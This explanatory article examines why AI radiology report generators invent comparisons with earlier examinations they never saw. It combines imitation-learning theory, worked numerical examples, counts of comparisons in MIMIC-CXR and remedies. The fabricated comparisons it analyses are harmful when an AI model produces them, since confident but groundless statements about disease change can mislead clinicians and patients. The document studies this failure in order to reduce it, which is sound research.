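# Invented comparisons with earlier examinations in AI-generated radiology reports

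## Why radiology reports mention earlier examinations

Radiology report generation is the automatic writing of a text report for a medical image. Most research on it concerns chest X-rays, and the systems learn from archived reports that radiologists wrote during hospital work. Those reports contain many comparison statements, which say that something has or has not changed since a prior examination (an earlier imaging study of the same patient). Typical wording includes "unchanged", "new" and "has worsened". Systems that receive only the current examination often write the same phrases, although they have nothing to compare it with. A comparison statement from such a system is an invented comparison. Researchers also call it a hallucinated prior, a prior-comparison hallucination or a temporal hallucination.

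### Reading an X-ray beside earlier ones

Radiologists usually have more than one image to consult. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes the routine at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The radiologist has a short text on the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and earlier imaging, and can view previous images beside the current one on the workstation. The radiologist dictates while reading, and speech recognition software transcribes the dictation.

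Earlier images matter because many conditions look alike on a single X-ray. An opacity, a patch that is whiter than the lung around it, can be an infection such as pneumonia, which needs treatment, or an old scar, which usually doesn't. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) reprints a report in which the radiologist saw that an opacity at the base of the right lung had increased since the last X-ray and read it as pneumonia. *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (Miura, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes a report in which linear opacities low in the left lung were unchanged, and the radiologist read them as scarring.

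Sometimes the change is the main evidence. Another report in the same paper describes lung vessels that look more prominent than before, so the radiologist could not rule out mild edema, a build-up of fluid. That patient also had a fine network of opacities that had not changed over several X-rays. The radiologist could attribute the opacities to chronic inflammation because an earlier CT scan had led to that diagnosis.

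Comparison also shows whether a treatment is working. Bannur and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, call both this and tracking disease crucial. Doctors order many chest X-rays to check the position of pacemakers, tubes and lines, so reports record which devices have been added, moved or removed. A remark that a tube is gone is a comparison, even without a word like "previous". *LLM-RG4* (2024) therefore sorts reports by the inputs behind them using rules that check for explicit mentions of removed tubes, clips and similar devices.

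### The sections of a report

Radiologists divide a report into titled sections. The indication gives the reason for the examination, and the comparison section lists the earlier studies the radiologist consulted. The findings section contains the detailed observations, and the impression is a short conclusion.

*A Survey on Deep Learning and Explainability for Automatic Report Generation* (Messina, Pino and colleagues, 2020) includes a typical example. The patient is a man with chest pain. The comparison section lists earlier chest radiographs, with the date blanked out for privacy. The findings describe a normal heart outline, clear lungs and a "stable calcified granuloma", a small hardened nodule, in the right upper lung. The impression is that there is no acute disease of the heart or lungs. It does not mention the nodule, which makes sense for something old that has not changed.

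Pavlopoulos, Kougia and colleagues (2021) observe in *Diagnostic Captioning* that the comparison section may carry some information from earlier examinations, but never the whole earlier report or the images. Bannur and colleagues note that the section also indicates whether the radiologist had access to the earlier study while writing, not just whether one existed.

The results of the comparison appear in the findings and the impression. *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) describes the impression as a summary that takes the patient's previous studies into account. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that either section may contain a conclusion that does not follow from the current images. This matters because researchers train report generators to write these two sections.

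### MIMIC-CXR

Most of the studies use MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-ray images and 227,835 reports for 65,379 patients at the Boston hospital. Johnson and colleagues first identified everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then extracted all of those patients' chest X-rays and reports from the same years. The collection therefore includes several examinations for many patients, more than 67% according to Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) in *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation*.

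Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that 66% of the reports had a findings section, 82% had an impression and 68% had a comparison section.

To protect privacy, Johnson and colleagues replaced names, dates and other identifying details with three underscores, so a sentence that once gave the date of an earlier X-ray now has a blank there. They also shifted all of a patient's dates into a fictitious future by the same amount, which keeps the examinations in order. Later researchers sort each patient's studies by date and time. Pavlopoulos and colleagues state that hidden dates make it impossible to identify a patient's previous examinations, but Johnson and colleagues made the collection, and their account is the one to trust. The collection includes a patient's earlier X-rays, if any were taken in the years it covers, but most early systems trained on MIMIC-CXR did not use them.

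### How a report generator learns

A standard generator has an image encoder, which turns the X-ray into numbers, and a text decoder, which turns those numbers into words. *RATCHET* (Hou, Kaissis and colleagues, 2021) describes a generator whose encoder shrinks the X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and converts it into a grid of 7 by 7 regions, each described by 1,024 numbers. The decoder uses this grid as it writes the report one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word.

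Training uses pairs of an image I and the report S that a radiologist wrote about it. At every position in the report the decoder receives the image and the radiologist's actual words up to that point, and must predict the next token. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the following sum as large as possible over the whole archive:

log p(S | I) = Σₜ log p(Sₜ | I, S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁; θ)

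Each term is the log of the probability that the model assigns to the token the radiologist used. If the report reads "heart size is unchanged", the sum is larger when the model assigns a higher probability to "unchanged" after "heart size is". The formula does not include the earlier X-ray, which was the radiologist's reason for writing "unchanged".

To write a new report, the trained model starts from the image and an opening marker, predicts a token, adds it to the text and repeats. It stops at an end marker or, in this system, after 128 tokens. Newer generators use a large language model as the decoder, with an adapter that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator of this kind, also trained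 by next-token prediction on MIMIC-CXR.

A generator that receives only the current examination is a single-image model, even if that examination includes both a frontal and a side view. Among the 40 early systems that Messina and colleagues surveyed, 32 took one image, six took two views and two took any number of images, such as the slices of a CT scan. Single-image models were common partly because most of these systems adapted designs from image captioning, where a program describes an everyday photograph without an earlier one for comparison.

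The choice of dataset also discouraged comparison with earlier examinations. In the survey, 22 of the 40 systems used IU X-ray, a smaller collection from Indiana, and only one used the newer MIMIC-CXR. IU X-ray has one report per patient, so nobody could have trained a model on it to compare examinations, yet its reports still contain comparisons. Pavlopoulos and colleagues print one that begins "No change" and goes on to report no change in a large hiatus hernia.

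Longitudinal models, which also receive images or reports from earlier examinations, came into wider use later. For example, the prompt in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) includes the patient's earlier X-ray and its findings when available.

### What is wrong with an invented comparison

In one example from Miura and colleagues, the patient had a pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall), and the radiologist compared the X-ray with earlier ones. Two generators, one by the same group and an older one named R2Gen, wrote reports on the same patient without being given any earlier examinations.

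| | Radiologist | Model of Miura and colleagues | R2Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid on the right | Large, unchanged | Improved | Increased |
| Fluid on the left | None | None | Increased, now moderate |
| Collapsed or scarred tissue at the right base | Stable | "Persistent" | Not mentioned |
| Heart and nearby structures | Hard to assess, appear unchanged | "Unchanged" | Heart size unchanged and normal |

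Leaving out repeated sentences, four of the six sentences in the model's report are comparison statements. The report opens "As compared to prior chest radiograph", but the model never saw that radiograph. Even a correct comparison, such as the one about the outline of the heart, is a fault because the model had no grounds for it and could have written the same about someone having a first X-ray. Banerjee and colleagues give an example that refers to a different kind of examination, with signs of emphysema "as seen on prior CT".

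The reported change may also be false. Here the radiologist judged the fluid on the right to be unchanged, but one model reported an improvement and the other an increase. A doctor who trusted the first model might conclude that treatment was working, and one who trusted the second might intensify it. The wording doesn't distinguish the lucky guess about the heart from the wrong one about the fluid, so a radiologist editing such a draft has to check every comparison in it.

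A comparison can also leave out the current state of what it describes. Banerjee and colleagues point to the sentence "cardiac size is unchanged", which does not tell the reader whether the heart is enlarged. This does little harm between radiologists, because the earlier report holds the answer, but an invented comparison has no such report behind it. Miura and colleagues encountered the same gap in meaning when they built training data for a program that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Their rules treat a "normal" outline of the heart and an "unchanged" one as neither implying nor contradicting each other. For the same reason, Ramesh and colleagues told the medical annotators who edited their test reports to replace "heart size is stable" with a description of the heart's current state, rather than simply delete it.

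An invented comparison is a different error from an invented finding. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes a similar known weakness to invented findings in image captioning, where programs mention objects that are not in the scene. In the case above, R2Gen invented a finding when it reported fluid on the left, where the radiologist found none. Anyone with the current X-ray can catch this error, but checking whether the fluid on the right has grown also requires the earlier X-ray.

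A sentence can also describe the image correctly and still invent a comparison. *ChEX* (2024), which presents a system that describes chosen regions of a chest X-ray, prints three generated reports that contain every abnormality the radiologists had noted. Some of these reports also call an abnormality "new" or "unchanged", and the paper classes those words as hallucinations. Better image recognition would reduce mistakes about what is in the image, but a model still could not determine what is new without an earlier examination.

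### How researchers came to see it as a problem

In 2019, before anyone had objected to invented comparisons, Liu and colleagues published generated reports that begin "as compared to the previous radiograph, there is no relevant change". They considered such openings a strength of the model, because radiologists also start with general information such as the views taken and the previous comparison. In the same paper, they acknowledged as a limitation that their model treats each image in isolation, but they did not connect this limitation to the openings.

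In 2020, Miura and colleagues wrote that neither their model nor any previous one could capture a comparison with an earlier study, because none took a patient's past reports as input. They were concerned with comparisons that the model failed to make, and did not discuss the ones it made up.

In July 2021, Hou and colleagues explicitly noted that all the models they tested sometimes opened a report with "In comparison with the previous...", which they attributed to imitation of the training set. One of their examples, which begins "In comparison with the study of ___, there is little overall change", supports this explanation because the model copied even the blank that the privacy software had left in place of a date.

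Ramesh and colleagues devoted a 2022 paper to this fault and removed comparisons from the training reports. They argued that earlier work on the factual accuracy of generated reports had not dealt with it, and they showed examples from three systems. One of these, CXR-RePaiR, picks existing reports or sentences that best match the image rather than composing text, but it still returned the statement that an enlargement of the heart "may have progressed". In 2024, Banerjee and colleagues called the invention of earlier examinations a long-established problem.

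## Theory: copying a writer who saw more than the model

Training a report generator on archived reports is a form of imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's recorded choices. The simplest kind, behaviour cloning, raises the probability of whatever the expert did, and next-token training does this with a radiologist's words. Researchers working on robots, games and self-driving cars have studied what happens when the expert had information that the learner lacks. Their results explain why report generators invent comparisons and indicate what each remedy can achieve.

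### The average over unseen histories

Let x be the current image, y the report, and h the patient's history as the radiologist knew it, including whether a prior examination exists and what it showed. Radiologists write from both x and h, so their reports follow the probabilities p(y | x, h). A single-image model receives only x, so it has to assign the same report probabilities, q(y | x), to all patients whose images look alike, even if their histories differ.

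The average loss that training reduces is

E[−log q(y | x)] = H(y | x) + E[KL(p(y | x) ‖ q(y | x))]

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the report that remains for anyone who has only the image, and no single-image model can reduce it. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies of reports among patients with that image. It reaches zero only when the two are equal, so training drives the model towards

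p(y | x) = Σₕ p(h | x) p(y | x, h)

A model that sees only the image learns to produce an average of the reports that radiologists would write for each possible history, weighted by how common that history is among patients with such an image. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves the same result for agents that learn to act by copying a better-informed teacher. The paper calls this policy averaging, and the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap. The proof assumes that the student can represent any function of its inputs, so the gap does not come from a weak model.

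*behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the sum in an equivalent way. Drawing a report from p(y | x) has the same result as picking a plausible history at random and then writing as if it were known. The guess sounds confident because the radiologists who wrote such sentences had seen the earlier X-ray.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that an X-ray shows a small pleural effusion, and that 70% of patients with such an X-ray have a prior examination. Among those patients, the effusion is unchanged in 60%, larger in 25% and smaller in 15%. Suppose also that radiologists always compare with the prior examination when they can, and otherwise write a plain sentence such as "There is a small effusion".

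A single-image model that learns perfectly gives the plain sentence a probability of 0.30. It gives "unchanged" 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, "increased" 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 and "decreased" 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105.

The model's output depends on how it turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable option, so the model writes "unchanged" for every patient with this X-ray. That is wrong for 58% of them, because 30% have no prior examination and 28% have an effusion that grew or shrank.

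Sampling instead picks an option at random according to the probabilities. The model then writes a comparison for 70% of patients and uses "unchanged", "increased" and "decreased" exactly as often as the radiologists did, so counting these words would not distinguish the two sets of reports. But the model's choice does not depend on the individual patient's history, so its comparison is right only when it matches the radiologist's by chance. This occurs in 0.42² + 0.175² + 0.105² = 22% of all reports, or 31% of those that contain a comparison.

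Greedy decoding can also make small differences between hospitals look large. "Unchanged" is the most probable option only if more than 62.5% of these patients have a prior examination. At a hospital where 60% do, "unchanged" would have a probability of 0.36 and the plain sentence 0.40. Greedy decoding would never produce a comparison there, while sampling would produce one for 60% of these patients.

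### Why more data or a better image encoder does not help

More training data brings the model's probabilities closer to p(y | x), but a model that matched p(y | x) exactly would still invent comparisons. In the example, such a model has an average loss of 1.27 (using natural logarithms). A model that gave the plain sentence a probability of 0.97 and each comparison 0.01 would invent far fewer comparisons, but its loss would be 3.23. Training would therefore push it back towards inventing them.

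*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) shows the same limit with a driving example. Drones film cars on a highway, and a program learns from the footage when to accelerate. The drivers reacted partly to the tail light of the car in front, which the drones could not record. In a simplified version where every quantity is 0 or 1, the driver always chooses correctly and earns a reward of 1. A program that perfectly copies the driver's behaviour, given what the drones recorded, earns 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

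A better image encoder extracts more from the current X-ray, but that X-ray does not show how an effusion looked last week. It does contain clues to whether earlier X-rays exist. A breathing tube, or the look of a portable X-ray taken at the bedside, suggests a hospital inpatient who has probably had several. If an encoder picks up these clues and the probability of a prior examination rises from 70% to 95%, sampling will produce comparisons for 95% of such patients, so a better encoder can increase the number of comparisons. A drain next to the effusion may even suggest that the fluid has decreased, which makes the model's guess more likely to be right, but the model is still guessing without the earlier image.

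Kang, Lee and colleagues provide some evidence in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) that larger models do not solve the problem. They trained three medical models to write impressions from a single image and scored how well the clinical findings agreed with the radiologists'. On the test set, the models with 3, 4 and 7 billion parameters scored 54.3, 52.7 and 49.3 respectively. The two larger models scored about 57 when they were also given other views, the indication and earlier studies. These are different models with different earlier training, so size may not be the reason for the decline.

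### What a prompt can reveal about the history

Many generators also receive text, such as the indication or the comparison section. This text can make some patient histories more likely than others without showing what the earlier X-ray looked like. In one example from Kang, Lee and colleagues, the patient is on dialysis and has just had a breathing tube inserted. The comparison line reads "Prior imaging at an unspecified time". The radiologist's impression, which the model must learn to produce, describes a worsened opacity at the base of the left lung and a mild improvement in the lung vessels. The comparison line shows that earlier imaging existed, but gives no evidence for either "worsened" or "improvement".

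If the dataset contains earlier studies, the researchers add them to the prompt. Otherwise, the model has only the description of the current examination. The next table shows the made-up effusion example with different amounts of information.

| The model receives the image and | Plain | "Unchanged" | "Increased" | "Decreased" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.175 | 0.105 |
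| A note that an earlier X-ray exists | 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| A note that none exists | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An earlier X-ray with less fluid | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A note that an earlier X-ray exists makes the model write a comparison every time. Under sampling, 44.5% of these comparisons are correct, up from 31%, because the model no longer writes comparisons when there is no earlier X-ray. It still cannot identify which effusions have grown. A note that no earlier X-ray exists is more useful because it removes every invented comparison without requiring any image. This only works if the training data included such notes and they were accurate.

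Other text, such as the indication, can reveal part of the change. Kang, Lee and colleagues print a report whose indication mentions a large effusion and a recent needle drainage. The radiologist describes a moderate effusion and a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) that is "new from prior exam". Needle drainage can cause a pneumothorax, so a model could guess "new" more reliably from the indication than from the image alone.

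### When copying an expert works

Zhang and colleagues worked out when copying is safe. If the learner sees everything that influenced the expert's choice, behaviour cloning matches the expert's performance. If some inputs are missing, a causal diagram can guarantee success only when the learner's inputs account for everything that influences both the expert's choice and its outcome. In the driving example, copying would work if the tail light affected what drivers did but not whether their actions were right.

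Only some sentences in a radiology report meet this condition. A model can learn to write "there is a small effusion" by imitation, because whether it is true depends only on the current image. Whether "the effusion is unchanged" is true also depends on the earlier X-ray, which the model does not see. The earlier X-ray is therefore an unobserved confounder, a hidden common cause of the radiologist's words and of whether they are true. Diagnoses that rest on a comparison, such as calling an unchanged opacity a scar, have the same confounder.

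*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes hidden causes that the expert could see from those that nobody recorded or saw. Earlier X-rays are of the first kind, and hospital archives contain many of them, so developers can often recover the missing input, which a robot's designer may not be able to do.

A learner with less information than its teacher may also never see safe behaviour demonstrated. In a game described by Weihs and colleagues, one door has a reward of 1 but needs a code. Of the other doors, one has a reward of 2 and the rest have a reward of −2. The teacher knows which door is best and opens it immediately, so a student that copies the teacher without this knowledge picks randomly among the doors that need no code. With four doors in total, it loses two thirds of a point on average. It never learns to enter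 the code, because the teacher never needed to. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) likewise points out that an expert who already knows the answer does not demonstrate the exploration needed to find it.

The fit with radiology is only partial. Archives contain reports on first examinations that make no comparisons, so the safe behaviour is present in the training data. However, a radiologist who has the earlier X-ray on the screen has no reason to write that it is unavailable. The archive therefore has few examples of the right response when an earlier X-ray may exist but the model has not received it, which is the usual situation for a single-image model.

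### How one invented comparison leads to others

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a further fault called self-delusion. In its example, there are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's games lacks this information, so it picks a box at random. Because the chosen box always had the prize in the training data, the model then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the correct probability is one half.

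Something similar can happen within a report, because the model predicts each word from the words it has already written. In a radiologist's report, "as compared to the previous radiograph" is good evidence that such a radiograph exists, and the model treats its own words as the same kind of evidence. In the effusion example, the probability of a prior examination rises from 70% to 100% once the model writes "unchanged", so the sentence on the heart becomes more likely to contain a comparison too. Invented comparisons should therefore cluster in the same reports. The generated report in the previous section fits this pattern, with comparisons in four of its six sentences, but it is only one case.

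Ortega and colleagues note that self-delusion is a separate problem from ordinary confounding. Averaging over histories explains the first invented comparison, and self-delusion explains why more follow. They solve self-delusion by treating the model's own actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about hidden facts. The probability of an earlier examination would then stay at 70% throughout the report. This would not prevent the first invented comparison, and it could produce a report that compares the effusion with an earlier X-ray and then describes the heart as if no earlier X-ray existed.

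Their solution is better suited to agents that see the results of their actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) tests a related solution in a game with a padlock. An agent trained on games played by experts who know the code correctly sets the digits that never change, guesses the rest, and then acts as though the lock were open. Further training on its own games reduces this delusion because those games include failed guesses. A generated report comes with no such feedback unless somebody checks it against the earlier X-ray.

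### Does training on unknown facts teach fabrication?

A similar argument has been made about chatbots. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said in a talk that a language model stores facts during its initial training, and that fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) teaches it a way of using them. It follows, Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, that a model learns to use its knowledge when it knows the answer in a training example, but otherwise learns either to memorise that one answer or, worse, to produce plausible answers without knowledge.

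Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory, and considers supervised training effective when the answer is in the supplied text. Radiology reports involve both cases, because a model can describe an effusion from the image but needs other information to compare it with an earlier examination. Goldberg's main difficulty is that developers can't tell which examples to label "I don't know", because nobody knows which facts a chatbot has stored. This is easier with a single-image model, because its developers know that every example lacks the earlier examination.

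Experiments on chatbots support part of the argument. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn new facts slowly in fine-tuning, and that their tendency to give false answers rises linearly as they learn them. But Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence that most of this effect comes from new facts interfering with stored facts about similar names. They taught models up to a million invented facts about places. When the places had realistic names, accuracy on facts the models already knew fell by up to 39 percentage points. When the names were random codes, it fell by no more than 4, although the models had learned just as many new facts. If fine-tuning mainly taught a habit of answering without knowledge, the names should not have mattered.

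This result has little bearing on invented comparisons. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, so they measure forgetting. A single-image model never received information about the patient's earlier effusion, so forgetting cannot be why that information is missing. The protections they tested, such as freezing parts of the model, preserve what the model had already learned and would not supply the missing history.

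Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) offer a closer match in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They propose that a model responds to unfamiliar questions with a "blind guess", the set of answers that best fits the unfamiliar training examples as a group. When they changed the training answers to unfamiliar multiple-choice questions so that half were B and half were C, the model's predictions on new unfamiliar questions moved towards the same split. "Unchanged" is a blind guess because it is the most common answer when the history is unknown.

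Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue more generally that a model fitted closely to accurate text will still make errors about facts with no learnable pattern. One of their theorems gives a minimum error rate based on the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, such as an obscure person's birthday. The reasoning also applies to radiology reports, since each patient's change is a separate fact, but the formula gives no useful minimum for them. It subtracts 2 divided by the number of wrong answers, which is negligible for a birthday, with 364 wrong answers, but equals 1 for a change in an effusion, with only two, so the minimum drops to zero or below. The theorem also assumes that all answers are equally likely, whereas "unchanged" is the most common.

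### Predictions for three remedies

**Editing the training reports.** If developers remove every comparison from the training reports, the model in the effusion example can only produce the plain sentence. It needs no new information and no change in design. If the editing misses one comparison in ten, sampling will produce a comparison for 7% of patients, and greedy decoding will produce none.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested the equivalent for trivia questions. Models trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When the researchers assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, how often the models gave that answer no longer depended on how familiar the question was. Partial editing should likewise lower the rate of comparisons without making the remaining ones more accurate.

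A sentence such as "the effusion has increased" does not describe the effusion's current state, so an editor with only the text must delete the finding or guess. Deleting findings teaches the model to omit them, and guessing adds errors. Removing comparison words also leaves diagnoses such as "scar" that depended on an earlier image, so the edited report may still contain conclusions that the model cannot support.

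After initial training, developers can instead penalise comparisons by lowering the reward for reports that contain them. These methods usually also limit how far the model may move from its original behaviour. With a reward r(y) and a limit of strength β, the best probabilities are proportional to p(y | x) · exp(r(y)/β). If the penalty makes each comparison 20 times less likely relative to the plain sentence, sampling will still produce one for about 10% of patients. A stronger penalty lowers this further but makes the model more likely to learn wordings that the penalty misses.

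It matters whether the penalty applies to all comparisons or only to false ones. Suppose that a correct comparison earns 1 point, a false one loses 1 and a plain sentence scores 0. "Unchanged" then earns 0.42 − 0.58 = −0.16 on average, so the plain sentence is better. If the prompt says that an earlier X-ray exists, "unchanged" earns 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and guessing is again the better choice. Kalai and colleagues propose larger penalties for cases that need more certainty. If the required confidence is 90%, a false answer loses 9 points, and the same guess would earn 0.60 − 9 × 0.40 = −3. Penalising every comparison is simpler for a single-image model, because it has no basis for any of them.

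Of the three remedies, only giving the model the earlier images and reports can make its comparisons true. This removes the cause of invented comparisons if the model receives everything the radiologist used. The Alignment Forum post warns that the generated report will give no sign of any omission, because the model fills the gap with another guess. A radiologist may have consulted a CT scan, an X-ray from another hospital or several older studies, and a model that receives only the most recent earlier X-ray would still have to guess about those.

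A longitudinal model also has to learn that an empty slot means it has no earlier examination to compare with. Kang, Lee and colleagues trained one model without clinical context and one with it, then tested both without any. A keyword count found comparisons in 22.9% of findings sections from the model trained without context and 10.7% from the model trained with it. For impressions, the figures were 43.8% and 25.8%. Comparisons probably remained partly because some training reports refer to studies outside the dataset, so the model saw comparisons even when the slot was empty.

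Extra inputs can also mislead a model. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving program that sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded driving well but fails on the road. The paper also reprints driving simulator results in which a program given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it. When it drove, however, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

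A single-image model has too little information, so causal confusion does not explain why it invents comparisons. Causal confusion becomes a risk when developers add earlier reports to the input. A patient's successive reports often resemble each other, so a model can lower its training loss by copying "unchanged" from the last report without comparing the images. The copied word will often be right for a stable patient but wrong when the patient's condition changes. If a model also drafted the last report, the copied comparison may itself be invented.

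## How often radiologists' reports contain comparisons

A single-image model learns how often comparisons accompany each kind of image, so the share of training reports that contain them is a rough guide to how often the model will write them. Estimates of this share for MIMIC-CXR range from about 40% to 76%. Much of the spread comes from differences in how researchers define a comparison and which reports or sections they count.

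### Counting keywords

Ramesh and colleagues read through MIMIC-CXR reports and concluded that references to earlier examinations were variations on 18 keywords. They found at least one of these in 173,822 reports, or 76.3%. The eight most common were:

| Keyword | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 105,244 | 46.2% |
| Unchanged | 65,037 | 28.5% |
| Prior | 56,572 | 24.8% |
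| Stable | 43,340 | 19.0% |
| Interval | 42,124 | 18.5% |
| Previous | 34,155 | 15.0% |
| Again | 25,257 | 11.1% |
| Increased | 25,163 | 11.0% |

The 76.3% is only an estimate, because a keyword does not always indicate a comparison. "Degenerative changes in the spine" describes wear that is visible on a single image, and "emphysematous changes" describes damaged lung tissue. Ramesh and colleagues asked a physician which uses of "change" referred to an earlier examination. They print eight example sentences and class only two as doing so. In one of those two, the radiologist reports no "active changes from chronic tuberculosis infection", which is a doubtful example of a comparison.

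Other keywords are ambiguous too. "Prior" can refer to an earlier treatment, and "increased" can mean denser than normal rather than denser than last time. A search for "change" may pick up "unchanged", which could help explain why "change" tops the list. But the list omits "new", so the search would miss a report whose only comparison is "new left pleural effusion".

A second table in the same paper counts instances of the keywords rather than reports, and it is inconsistent with the first. It lists 58,213 instances of "change", fewer than the 105,244 reports that contain the word according to the first table. Leaving out phrases like "degenerative changes" might explain that gap, but not why "unchanged", which nearly always marks a comparison, has 30,915 instances when 65,037 reports contain it. "Interval" and "increased" also have exactly the same number of instances, 15,019, which looks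 like a copying error. The second table may cover only the impression, the one section that the paper's generator writes, but that is a guess. The 76.3% is usable as a rough figure, but the instance counts are not.

### Counting lines

Banerjee and colleagues measured how much of a report consists of comparisons by counting the lines (roughly, sentences) that contained any of 43 words or word fragments, such as "compar", "stable" and "remov".

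| Sample of original reports | Reports | Lines | Lines with a fragment | Share | Per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 19,806 | 107,237 | 58,512 | 55% | 3.0 |
| Validation | 915 | 6,624 | 1,941 | 29% | 2.1 |
| Test | 1,383 | 11,448 | 4,749 | 41% | 3.4 |

The training share is high because Banerjee and colleagues chose only training reports with "compar" in the findings or impression. They needed examples of the fault they wanted to suppress. They did not apply this condition to the validation and test reports, but they did drop reports in which removing the comparisons would leave a section empty, such as an impression that reads only "No change". This probably makes the validation and test shares slightly too low.

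The test reports still contain more comparisons than the validation reports. This is probably because the official MIMIC-CXR test set has an unusually high share of abnormal cases, as *MAIRA-2* points out, and patients with abnormal findings more often have earlier examinations. The share in the validation reports may therefore be more typical of the collection.

The fragments also flag some lines that contain no comparison. For instance, "lower" matches the location "right lower lobe". Banerjee and colleagues checked the method on 165 AI-generated reports. It found an average of 0.76 lines with comparisons per report, while the radiologists found 0.63. If it overcounts by the same proportion in radiologists' reports, the test share falls from 41% to about 34%.

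GPT-4 gave a similar result. Before editing the test reports, it labelled 4,022 lines, or 35%, as depending at least partly on an earlier examination. About a quarter of those lines had no clear information about the current image. GPT-4 missed some comparisons, so the two figures may agree partly by luck, but about a third of lines is a reasonable estimate for the test reports.

### How the definition changes the count

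A narrower definition gives a much lower figure. *Learning to Exploit Temporal Structure for Biomedical Vision-Language Processing* (2023) found that around 40% of MIMIC-CXR reports have a progression label. These labels come from the dataset presented in *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning* (2021), which records whether something at a particular place in the chest has improved, worsened or stayed the same. A general remark such as "no significant interval change" names no place, so it would probably not receive a label.

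*LLM-RG4* gives a language model broader instructions. The model must look for hidden comparisons, always treat "stable" as a comparison, and include changes in treatment equipment. A report consisting only of "heart size is stable" therefore counts as containing a comparison.

*MAIRA-2* also uses a language model as the judge, and its method is the best tested of those described here. On 100 reports from each of three collections, the judge was right 96% to 98% of the time. The paper gives a background rate of 75% for findings sections in MIMIC-CXR. Among the 2,181 test samples with an earlier study in the collection, the rate was 92%. An appendix gives the rate as 40%, citing the earlier work on progression labels. A comparison between a model and "the rate in MIMIC-CXR" is therefore valid only if both use the same definition.

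In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), Tanno, Barrett and colleagues removed every training report in which they detected a reference to an earlier study. Together with other filters, such as one for reports without an impression, this cut the training examples from 222,758 to 90,968. Their search for comparisons therefore flagged at most 59% of the examples, well below the 76.3% from the keyword count.

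### How many examinations have an earlier one in the data

Zhou and colleagues note that more than 67% of MIMIC-CXR patients have several examinations. Of the reports themselves, 71% have an earlier one from the same patient in the collection. This is every report except each patient's first, or 162,456 of the 227,835 reports from 65,379 patients.

Developers can use fewer than this because they also need particular images and report sections. Zhou and colleagues describe a common way of preparing the data that keeps only patients with usable earlier examinations, which leaves 95,168 samples from 26,625 patients, about two fifths of the patients in the collection.

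*MAIRA-2* gives the share of samples that have an earlier study with both a report and a frontal image. It covers three datasets: MIMIC-CXR, PadChest, which comes from a hospital in Spain, and USMix, a private dataset from several US hospitals.

| Collection | Training samples with an earlier study | Test samples with an earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 64.2% | 88.6% |
| PadChest | 38.3% | 48.1% |
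| USMix | 0% | 0% |
| IU X-ray | Not used for training | 0% |

The MIMIC-CXR training figure may be slightly higher than the true share of studies, because the developers made a separate sample from each frontal image when an earlier study had several.

USMix has no information linking a patient's studies over time, but its reports can still refer to earlier ones. A zero in this table therefore does not mean that the patients had no earlier examinations. USMix also supplied more of MAIRA-2's training samples than any other collection.

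### When the earlier image is outside the dataset

Even in MIMIC-CXR, a patient's earliest X-ray may not be the first one they had. A radiologist in 2011, the first year the collection covers, could have compared a new X-ray with one from 2010 or with a CT scan. Researchers would then have the comparison but not the image it refers to.

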